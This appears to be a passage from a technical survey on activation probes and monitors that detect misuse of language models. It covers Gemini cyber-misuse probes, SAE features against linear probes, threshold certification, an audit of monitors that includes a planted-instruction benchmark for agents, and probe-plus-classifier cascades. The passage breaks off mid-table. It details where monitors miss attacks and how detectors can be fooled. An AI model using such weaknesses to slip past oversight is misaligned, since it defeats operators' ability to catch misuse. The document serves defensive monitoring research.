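Google DeepMind ran into both problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 prompts. These were mostly short attacks, selected and labelled by security experts, and short samples of harmless use. The tests deliberately used different data. For example, the everyday traffic in the training set came from one Google product, while the test traffic came from another and consisted entirely of coding requests. Other test sets covered hard negatives, conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and very long prompts. The team made the long prompts by adding whole software repositories to harmful or harmless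 requests, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The main probes were not trained on long prompts because doing so is so expensive.

Most of the new designs begin by passing each token's activation through a small neural network. They then use several "heads", each with its own learned weights, and add up the results. The existing design of this kind, the attention probe, gives each head a way to decide how much each token counts:

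head score = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, with aⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₙ))

Here vⱼ is the head's score for token j and uⱼ is its estimate of how relevant the token is. The head computes both from the token's activation. Because the weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1, a short harmful passage can still have little effect on the overall score of a long text. If ten harmful tokens each count a thousand times as much as an ordinary token, they get 99% of the total weight when there are 100 ordinary tokens, but only about 1% when there are 900,000.

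MultiMax, the team's first alternative, makes each head keep only its highest-scoring token. The design they selected for further tests, a rolling attention probe, computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and, early in the search, produced a version of MultiMax without having been given one. The search used some long prompts to score candidates, so generalisation from short prompts does not fully explain why its designs succeed on long ones.

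The table gives results for some of the detectors. The weighted error combines error rates from all the tests. A false alarm on everyday traffic counts ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a hard negative.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
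| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Final AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
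| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe with mean pooling missed nearly every long attack. The designs closest to a plain maximum caught almost all of them but raised too many false alarms. One MultiMax variant with twenty heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the resources. The rolling probe did almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

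No detector was best at everything. The selected probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, against 14% for prompted Flash, but Flash flagged more of the harmless security questions. In the main table, Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than every probe, so the table doesn't support Kramár and colleagues' claim that one of their probes, a variant of the rolling design, outperforms all the prompted models. Some probes do have lower errors in an appendix where missed attacks count a fifth as much, with the best at 0.87% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But at the threshold chosen under that weighting, the best probe missed 41% of the multi-turn attacks. It is safer to conclude that the best probes came close to the larger prompted models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The comparison was reasonably fair to the prompted models, because the team tried eight other sets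 of instructions and none reduced both kinds of error. Passing the probe's uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone.

Many of these rankings are uncertain. A probe's quality depends partly on the random numbers that training starts from, so the team trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They then simulated repeating this whole procedure to estimate how much the result would vary. The selected probe beat both linear probes in every simulated repetition, but it beat the final AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time, which is a tie. The prompted models' error bars reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of test cases, which the probes' error bars leave out, so the two measure different kinds of uncertainty.

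The linear baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. In a side test on public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a logistic regression trained by Kantamneni and colleagues, also a linear method, reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. If the linear probes in the cyber tests had the same problem, part of their error comes from poor tuning. Better tuning wouldn't fix mean pooling on long inputs, where the averaging itself is the problem.

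The study tests probes on one kind of misuse, at a single layer and only on what users send, so it doesn't show whether a probe could stop an answer partway through. Adaptive attacks, in which an attacker adjusts to the defence, remain unsolved for both probes and prompted models. Kramár and colleagues say that their wide error bars make it hard to recommend any single design. Still, their results clearly suggest that builders should give choosing a good design priority over repeating training runs. Picking the best of 100 training runs lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the typical run of the best design had an error of 2.5%, against 6.4% for the linear probe with mean pooling.

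### SAE features against plain probes

Researchers had good reason to expect SAE features to make better detectors. A plain probe can use any pattern in thousands of numbers, including accidental ones that disappear when the data change. A detector limited to a few features, each standing for one concept, should have fewer accidental patterns to use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that had invested heavily in SAEs, published a test of this idea in March 2025. They had assumed that "harmful intent" would be a fairly simple logical combination of basic concepts such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have a feature or a small cluster of features for each.

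The team trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on prompts from other datasets, including unfamiliar attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A plain linear probe was almost perfect on the test prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't separate even the training examples. A detector using about twenty features fitted the training data well but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the other datasets, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

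The SAE was part of the cause, evidently because it lost some of the information that helped the probe to generalise. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, performance barely changed on familiar data but fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, and they can't say how much each cause contributed. The task was also so easy for the plain probe that SAE features could at best have matched it. Still, the team decided to make research on SAEs a lower priority.

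These results are discouraging for written rules over features too. The twenty-feature detector could weight each feature to fit the data, whereas a rule usually treats a feature as on or off. Kantamneni and colleagues tried reducing features to on and off and found no significant benefit. Rules also compound the errors of the features they combine. Suppose two features independently activate on 80% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests each. A rule that requires both has a recall of 64% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. A rule that accepts either has a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of about 2%. Real features are rarely independent, so an operator has to measure the rule as a whole. The advantage of a rule is that a reviewer can see exactly why it raised an alarm.

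Kantamneni and colleagues asked the same question across 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. They trained a classifier on the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they took five ordinary methods and picked the one that did best on validation data for each task. Adding SAE features to the options made the average result slightly worse. They also tested the conditions where they expected features to help most. Features gave no average gain when examples were few or one class was rare, and ordinary logistic regression did better on average when labels were wrong or the data changed.

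The team also showed how a weak baseline can produce a positive result for SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE features slightly outperformed plain probes at detecting biology-related misuse when they took each feature's highest value across all the tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues had been using only the last token, where SAE features won on 2.2% of datasets. Pooling the features across tokens raised that to 19.6%, but the plain probe still used only one token. When the team replaced it with an attention probe, which also pools across tokens, the SAE features' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, their informal account of the project, the researchers say that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline.

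One possible objection is that nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so perhaps the features are right and the human labels wrong. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. It measures detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Linear probes trained to detect 4,096 of the known features averaged 0.974, and the best SAE reached about 0.88. Some gap is expected because only the probes had labels, but an operator who has labels has little reason to give up that accuracy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose dictionary of directions stayed frozen at random values. Using the single best feature for each task gave 77% accuracy with the ordinary SAE and 71% with the frozen one. Using five features gave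 87% and 78%. Training the dictionary helps, but a feature that predicts a label fairly well is only weak evidence that the SAE has found a concept the model uses.

Other studies have found advantages for SAE features. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, these findings need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in how they pool tokens, select features, train the classifier and choose a baseline. The case for SAE features is stronger when an operator has no examples of the bad behaviour. The operator can then train a detector on safe text alone to flag unusual text. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), switching from raw activations to SAE features raised the average AUROC of one such detector from 0.692 to 0.806. This is a large gain, but still far below what plain probes reach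 on many labelled tasks.

### Rakuten's detector for personal data

SAE features are also used in a commercial product. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built a system for this with Rakuten and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). The system runs a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main model and reads the small model's activations, so an operator could use the same arrangement even without access to the main model's activations. An SAE turns each token's activations into features, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) uses them to decide whether the token is part of some personal data.

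The team could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so it trained every detector on synthetic ones and tested it on real traffic in English and Japanese. The detector based on SAE features kept much more of its recall on real traffic than the one based on raw activations, and it also outperformed the attention probes. It was 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompted models of comparable accuracy. Reading Llama 3.1 8B's activations through the SAE gave an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same model to find personal data.

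Goodfire suggests several reasons its results differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, its SAE had a smaller dictionary, its detector judged single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. The last explanation has some support, because the features did not beat raw activations on English-only data. Notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with two Goodfire staff, list personal data among the tasks where features sometimes do worse.

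This account comes from Goodfire, which helped build the product, and it includes a result that weakens the case for SAEs. A fine-tuned text classifier based on DeBERTa, a much smaller model than Llama 3.1 8B, matched the SAE detector at finding items of personal data with exactly the right boundaries. It found more items than the SAE detector when the test required only half of an item's tokens. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning will be better for some operators. It argues that a company already running Llama 3.1 8B can add an SAE detector for each new rule at almost no extra cost, without changing its existing detectors. That would help a company with dozens of rules, but plain probes offer the same benefit. Rakuten's experience is good evidence that SAE features can perform better than other probes when the training data are synthetic, but much weaker evidence that the job needed an SAE.

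### What readable features still offer

SAE features can help people build better detectors even when they make worse detectors than a plain probe. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked at which features best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, one of the best seemed to detect question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this and some other accidental formatting differences before training the final detectors, so the SAE helped improve the plain probe that outperformed it. Because the flaw was in the data, an SAE for any reasonably capable model could have revealed it, so an operator can check its dataset with an SAE for a small open model before training a probe on a large one.

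Features can also reveal things nobody was looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a feature that activated on ungrammatical sentences and often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of the sentences it activated on really were ungrammatical. When the team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from the dataset, the majority vote differed from a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than a plain probe, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

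Readable features can also show why a detector fails. In one of the team's tasks, one feature recognised English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. The team translated the phrase into fifteen languages and found that the feature was most active in English and completely inactive in French. An operator who learned this about a monitor would know to test it in each language.

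None of this strictly requires an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where it scored highest, and found the same punctuation flaw that a feature had revealed in the dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. Features are more convenient, because public websites already hold labels and example passages for many of them, and because they split a detector's behaviour into parts, whereas a probe gives only one total. But the labels can mislead. One feature that identified text about Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Goodfire calls the features in its Rakuten detector very interpretable but hasn't published the results behind that statement.

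A reviewer who has to judge an alarm may benefit most from this splitting. Because an SAE rewrites an activation x as a sum of directions d with strengths a, an operator can break up a linear probe's score in the same way:

w · x = a₁(w · d₁) + a₂(w · d₂) + … + remainder

A linear probe might give 0.93 to the request for a script that lists machines running old file-server software, which corresponds to w · x = 2.6 if b is 0. That 2.6 might consist of 1.9 from a feature labelled "security bypass", 0.4 from "network administration", 0.1 from other features and an unlabelled remainder of 0.2 that the SAE failed to capture. The reviewer can look at which words activated "security bypass" and decide whether the activation was warranted. If most of the score comes from the remainder, the alarm may still be correct, but the reviewer can't use the features to explain it. The method works for a linear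 probe with mean pooling, but not directly for designs that pass activations through a neural network first, as the best Gemini probes do.

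## Setting the alarm threshold and testing it

AUROC gives an operator little help in choosing an alarm threshold, because it averages over every possible threshold, including those no operator would use. Suppose two monitors score the same requests. Monitor A scores every harmful request above 95% of the harmless ones, but the remaining 5% of harmless requests score higher still. Its AUROC is 0.95. Monitor B scores 60% of the harmful requests above every harmless one, and its scores for the other 40% are distributed like those of harmless requests, so its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, monitor A catches none of the harmful requests and monitor B catches about 60%.

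Few real monitors are this extreme, but a 1% limit isn't especially strict and is probably far too loose for a large service.

### When harm is rare

Suppose an operator monitors a million conversations and one in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Its precision is:

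precision = (h × recall) / (h × recall + (1 − h) × false positive rate) = 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

Here h is the share of conversations that are harmful. If an employee spends three minutes on each alarm, the operator pays for about 500 hours of work to find 90 harmful conversations.

Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught all 20 records would need a false positive rate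 of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. Axelsson doubted that detectors of the time could reach that rate and still catch half the intrusions. He also believed that security staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even if they had time to check each one.

One in 10,000 is a realistic rate for some of the things operators look for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for chatbot conversations with severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their picture of reality, and found each type at a rate of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Neither source measures deliberate misuse, which may be rarer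 or more common.

Such estimates are uncertain because researchers need some kind of detector to make them. OpenAI warns that its figures could change materially as its methods improve. If an operator estimated how common harm is by counting alarms from the monitor in the example, the result would be 1% of conversations, a hundred times the true rate. The operator would get a better estimate by having people review random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. The unflagged sample would have to be very large, though, because only 10 of the 989,911 unflagged conversations are harmful.

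### What one alarm counts against

The choice of alarm unit matters a lot for agents, because false alarms add up over the steps of a task. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a harmless ten-step task is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

So 40% of harmless ten-step tasks would raise an alarm, and 64% of twenty-step ones. To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks, the monitor could flag only about 0.5% of harmless steps.

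In practice errors are seldom independent. If an odd phrase in the user's instructions triggers the monitor at every step of some tasks and at no step of others, the rate per task stays at 5%. If no task has more than one false alarm, the rate per task is 50%. Gao points out that the rate per step is consistent with any rate per task between these two figures, and that testing on more steps won't narrow the range. The operator therefore has to count alarms over whole tasks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines the false alarm rate this way, counting a harmless output as one false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any step. This definition needs no assumption about how the errors are related.

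A monitor also has several chances to catch a harmful task, so recall can be higher per task than per step. The share of harmful cases also depends on the unit being counted. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but in 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. An operator who calculates precision from a false positive rate per message and a harm rate per user will get a meaningless result.

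For agents, "one task" can be ambiguous because a system may retry a task several times after failing. A reviewer may see one alarm for the whole series or one for each attempt. The operator has to choose between these before setting the threshold, since a threshold that works for single attempts may produce far too many alarms over a series of ten.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

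If the builders score harmless cases kept out of training and set the threshold at the value that 5% of them exceed, it will often be too low, because the sample may by chance contain too few high-scoring cases. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this method 1,000 times, with 1,000 cases each time, about half of them harmless. Only about half of the thresholds kept the actual false positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which repeats the estimate on several parts of the data and averages the results, did no better.

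To be confident of staying under the limit, the builders need a margin. Let α be the limit on false positives and δ the accepted risk that the true rate is above it. Suppose the builders score m harmless cases and set the threshold at the highest of these scores. The threshold is too low only if none of the m cases came from the top-scoring fraction α of harmless traffic. Each case misses that fraction with probability 1 − α, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. This has to be no more than δ, which gives the minimum stated in *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018):

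m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05 and the minimum is 59 cases. The table gives the minimum for stricter limits and what each limit would mean for the million conversations if recall stayed at 90%. In practice, a stricter limit requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall.

| Limit on false positives | Harmless cases needed | False alarms per million conversations | Precision at 90% recall |
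|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 299 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 | 47% |

The cases must be independent and come from the same kind of traffic the monitor will handle in use. Three thousand messages from forty users are closer to forty independent cases than to three thousand. The cases must also be counted in the same unit as the alarm rate, so an operator who counts alarms per task needs 2,995 harmless tasks to certify a limit of 0.1%.

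With only the minimum of 59 cases, the threshold must be the highest harmless score. This is stricter than the 5% limit requires, and the false positive rate averages about 1.7%. More cases allow a lower threshold, which improves recall. With 372 cases, Gao could set the threshold for the 5% limit at the twelfth-highest score.

Builders who accept a weaker guarantee need fewer harmless cases. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish a limit that holds on average, over all the samples the builders might have drawn, from one that holds with high probability for the sample they did draw. By their formula, 19 harmless cases are enough for a 5% limit on average. But an operator sets only one threshold at a time, and with 19 cases there is a 38% chance that it exceeds the limit, so the average guarantee offers little assurance.

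None of this guarantees anything about recall, because the formula doesn't involve harmful cases. A monitor that gave every conversation a random score could be certified at the 5% limit with 59 harmless cases, and it would catch 1.7% of attacks on average. Recall depends on how well the scores separate harmful cases from the highest-scoring harmless ones. Schirmer and colleagues tested this by changing only the source of the scores. They monitored a model's solutions to maths problems, once using another model trained to check each step and once using the probabilities that the solving model gave its own words, which required no extra computation. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, the checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions and the probabilities caught about 50%.

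Agent monitors vary just as widely. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the text record of an agent's work to predict whether its task would fail. With a nominal false alarm limit of 10%, average recall ranged from 56.1% to 93.0% across four benchmarks. High recall is of little use, however, if the alarms come too late. Two of the simpler detectors that *PrefixGuard* tested caught at least 81% of failed tasks on three of the benchmarks, but raised the alarm just before the task ended, when there was little left to prevent. *CURA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate a computer, had a recall of 28% with a certified false alarm limit of 5%, and 42% with a limit of 10%. The actual false alarm rates were 2.4% and 6.6%, but the builders measured them on the same successful tasks they had used to set the thresholds, so they aren't an independent check.

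### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao tested whether activation monitors with a good AUROC also make good alarms. The audit covers four settings:

- **High-stakes requests.** The monitor judges whether what a user has asked is high-stakes.
- **Refusals.** The monitor predicts whether a model will refuse a request before the model has written anything.
- **Planted instructions.** In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, a tool returns text containing instructions that the user never gave. The monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out.
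- **Browser tasks.** In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works in customer-management software, and the monitor predicts whether it will fail.

In each setting, Gao built one detector that used only visible information, one that used activations, and one that combined the two. Except for high-stakes requests, the first detector included forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters, which made it a strong baseline. Gao then used separate harmless cases to set thresholds that would keep the false-alarm rate within limits of 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence, and measured recall on the test cases without changing the detectors or thresholds.

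| Setting | Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% limit | Recall at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text only | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| High-stakes requests | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text only | 0.899 | 61% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Planted instructions | Text only | 0.786 | 5% | 58% |
| Planted instructions | Text and activations | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
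| Planted instructions | Activations, averaged over the prompt | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% | 11% |
| Browser tasks | Text only | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Browser tasks | Text and activations | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

The results for high-stakes requests are the strongest evidence for using activations. Adding them raised the AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised recall at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%. At the 10% limit the gain was smaller and could be due to chance. Even with an AUROC of 0.957, the combined monitor still missed more than a third of the high-stakes requests at the 5% limit. Gao had decided beforehand that a useful monitor should catch at least 80% at both limits, and no monitor did. Gao acknowledges that 80% is this project's own rule, and an operator with no other defence might find 64% useful.

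For planted instructions, the monitor with the highest AUROC in the setting caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% false-alarm limit. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a single alarm on a harmless attempt made the whole case a false alarm. The threshold therefore had to be above the highest harmless score in nearly all of a hundred cases, and no harmful attempt scored above that threshold.

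The AUROC of 0.922 and the recall of zero are not strictly comparable, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the recall counts whole cases. Zero out of 38 is also consistent with a true recall of up to about 9%, but even at 9% the monitor would be useless for this purpose. Gao's main activation monitor for this setting, which read only the last token, caught 2 of the 38.

The choice of unit made a large difference. At the 5% limit, the text detector caught 5% of positive cases with ten attempts per case, and 36% when Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case. The 36% is a rough figure because Gao did the recalculation after seeing the main results, and only 14 cases were positive with one attempt.

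At the 10% limit, the thresholds for planted instructions failed in a different way. The main activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the other two main detectors flagged 20%. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, the chance of flagging 14 or more would have been about 0.2%. The two sets used the same benchmark, model and software and differed only in the users' tasks, but that difference was apparently enough to break the guarantee.

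For browser tasks, Gao had 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. The formula requires 59 for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

A side experiment on refusals suggests that builders shouldn't train for AUROC either. Gao trained a monitor to optimize its ranking of cases only in the range where fewer than 10% of harmless cases raise an alarm. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The approach needs further testing, because Gao trained this monitor after seeing the test results, and a version designed for the 5% limit made recall much worse.

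The audit has serious limits. It has only one author. The agents ran on a model with 7 billion parameters and the refusals came from one with 3 billion, both much smaller than the models that large companies monitor. The 38 positive cases are fewer than the 40 that Gao had required in advance, and all involve one type of attack. For refusals, 207 of the 969 test requests had also appeared in the training data, although recall was almost as good on the rest. The four settings aren't a random sample of monitors, so nobody can use them to estimate how often monitors fail.

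Gao found that activation monitors clearly improved recall in two of the four settings, and does not claim that they always fail. Gao concludes that a good probe result does not establish that an alarm policy is valid, which is what an operator needs to know. The evidence is easily strong enough for that conclusion, because even one monitor with a high AUROC and no useful recall shows that AUROC can't be relied on.

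### A test plan

The online shop that wants to catch false refund statements chose a false-alarm limit of 1% per conversation. It can test its monitor as follows.

The shop needs one set of chats to train the monitor, another to set the threshold and a third for the final test, with all chats about the same order in the same set. Huang and colleagues used 70% of their data for training and 10% each for choosing between versions of the monitor, setting the threshold and the final test. For a 1% limit, the shop needs at least 299 correct chats about different orders to set the threshold. With 1,000, it could use the fifth-highest score as the threshold instead of the highest and catch more false statements. If the shop adjusts the threshold after a bad final test, it needs new chats for the next test, because the old ones have now helped to set the threshold.

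The final test also needs enough bad cases. If the monitor caught 34 out of 38 false refund statements, its measured recall would be 89%, but its true recall could be anywhere from about 75% to 97%. The shop's ledger makes such cases fairly easy to find. For rarer and more dangerous behaviour, operators usually have to construct test cases, and the recall they measure applies only to cases like the ones they thought of.

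**Tests should include hard harmless cases, with their false positive rate reported separately.** For the shop, these would be chats in which an angry customer accuses the assistant of lying and the assistant's answer is correct. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security and 11.5% of harmless security conversations with several turns. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7%, so the problem is not limited to probes. The team had set the probes' thresholds on ordinary requests and short attacks, without any hard cases. If security questions made up 1% of harmless traffic, the selected probe's overall false positive rate would be 0.76%, and readers could not tell from that figure that harmless security questions triggered false alarms almost ten times as often as ordinary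 requests.

Hard cases also test what the monitor has learned to detect. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on an agent that reads web pages, to recognise screenshots with a banner containing malicious instructions. Its AUROC was 0.998 when the harmless examples were ordinary pages. They then added harmless banners to the same screenshots, in the same position, font and colour. When these banners contained gibberish, they could no longer show that the probe distinguished them from malicious ones better than chance. The probe may have learned mostly to detect banners, though a test with only 20 tasks doesn't prove that it ignored their content. Li and colleagues would accept only the claim that it distinguishes clean pages from this attack on this data.

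**Results are more useful when broken down by user group and language.** In Gao's test on planted instructions, the text detector's false positive rate at the 5% limit was 2.7% overall. Both false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. A shop with customers in several countries could easily have the same problem with a language that is rare in its training data, just as the "living room" feature was inactive in French.

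A certified limit for all customers together doesn't guarantee the same limit for any one group. To certify 1% separately for each of ten languages, the shop needs 299 correct chats in each, or 2,990 in total. Each certificate still has a 5% chance of being wrong, so there could be a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. Cutting the risk for each language to 0.5% keeps the overall risk to at most 5%, but requires 528 chats per language. If the shop can't collect that many in Finnish, for example, it should report how many Finnish chats it tested and how many raised alarms, without claiming a limit.

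Operators should compare the probe with a detector that sees only the text, using the same chats, the same moment in the conversation and the same limit on false alarms. Part of this comparison can be very simple. Li and colleagues also tested probes on malicious instructions hidden in a page's underlying text or in a tool's output, where the AUROC was 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that used four numbers, including the prompt's length and how much longer it was than its clean version, scored 1.000. Operators could not use this classifier on live traffic, where there is no clean version to compare with. But it showed that prompt length revealed which prompts in this dataset contained malicious instructions, so a high probe score would not have shown that the probe detected the meaning of the instructions.

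The shop should also train a good text classifier on the same chats and count how many more false statements the activation monitor catches. In Gao's audit, adding activations to the text detector caught many more high-stakes requests at the 5% limit. For planted instructions, the detectors with and without activations made identical decisions on all 38 positive cases at the 10% limit. If the shop also finds no difference, it can still choose the activation monitor because it is cheaper or faster, but it has no evidence that activations reveal false statements the text classifier would miss.

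## Combining internal signals with other safeguards

On a million conversations, the monitor with a false positive rate of 1% raised 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. That is far too many to block, and more than most operators could afford to have people read. The operator can instead pass every alarm to a second, more expensive detector. If this detector keeps 95% of the correct alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 86 correct alarms and 200 false ones remain, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 30%. At three minutes an alarm, reviewers need about 14 hours instead of 500. However, overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, so the two stages together miss four or five more conversations than the monitor alone.

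### The cascade rule

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade of this type from a probe and a larger language model. It uses two thresholds on the probe's score:

- At or below the lower threshold, the system treats the request as harmless.
- Between the two thresholds, it asks the larger model and follows that model's verdict.
- At or above the upper threshold, it treats the request as harmful.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.95. The request for a script that lists machines running old file-server software scored 0.31, so the larger model would classify it. The cascade would treat a request that scored 0.97 as harmful and let through an attack that scored 0.1, both without running the larger model. Later stages therefore can't correct the error when an attack scores below the lower threshold or a harmless request scores above the upper one.

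The simplest way to set the thresholds is to widen a band evenly around the probe's ordinary threshold until the budget runs out. But some prompts cost far more to check than others, so Kramár and colleagues also searched over all pairs of thresholds. Consulting the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 8% of requests gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. If both figures describe the same setting, the requests sent to Flash were cheaper than average to check, presumably because few were very long.

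The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that the cascade consults the larger model on less than 10% of cases and still misses fewer attacks than that model alone. The graph it cites plots the weighted error, which combines misses and false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from fewer misses. The error bars also overlap at most settings. The evidence that the cascade saves compute is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

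Past a certain point, sending more requests to the larger model raised the error, which means that the probe's confident classifications were on balance better than the larger model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most expensive model in the test, was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested a similar design, in which a language model reviews a fixed share of the conversations, those where the probe is least certain. The combination sometimes outperformed both the probe and the language model, even when the language model alone was worse than the probe, as with a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 with only a billion parameters. Not every language model produced this gain. A weaker model can help only if it correctly classifies some of the conversations where the probe is uncertain.

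### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

The Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe has no upper threshold. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reply, a linear probe scores the exchange so far. If the score crosses a single threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two raw scores, before applying σ:

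final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe can't cause a refusal unless the classifier has also scored the text, but a very high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score. For example, if the system refused whenever the final score was above 0 (an invented threshold), a probe score of 8 and a classifier score of −4 would give a final score of 2.6, and the system would refuse.

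Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The table compares this system with three that Anthropic built without probes. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

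| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
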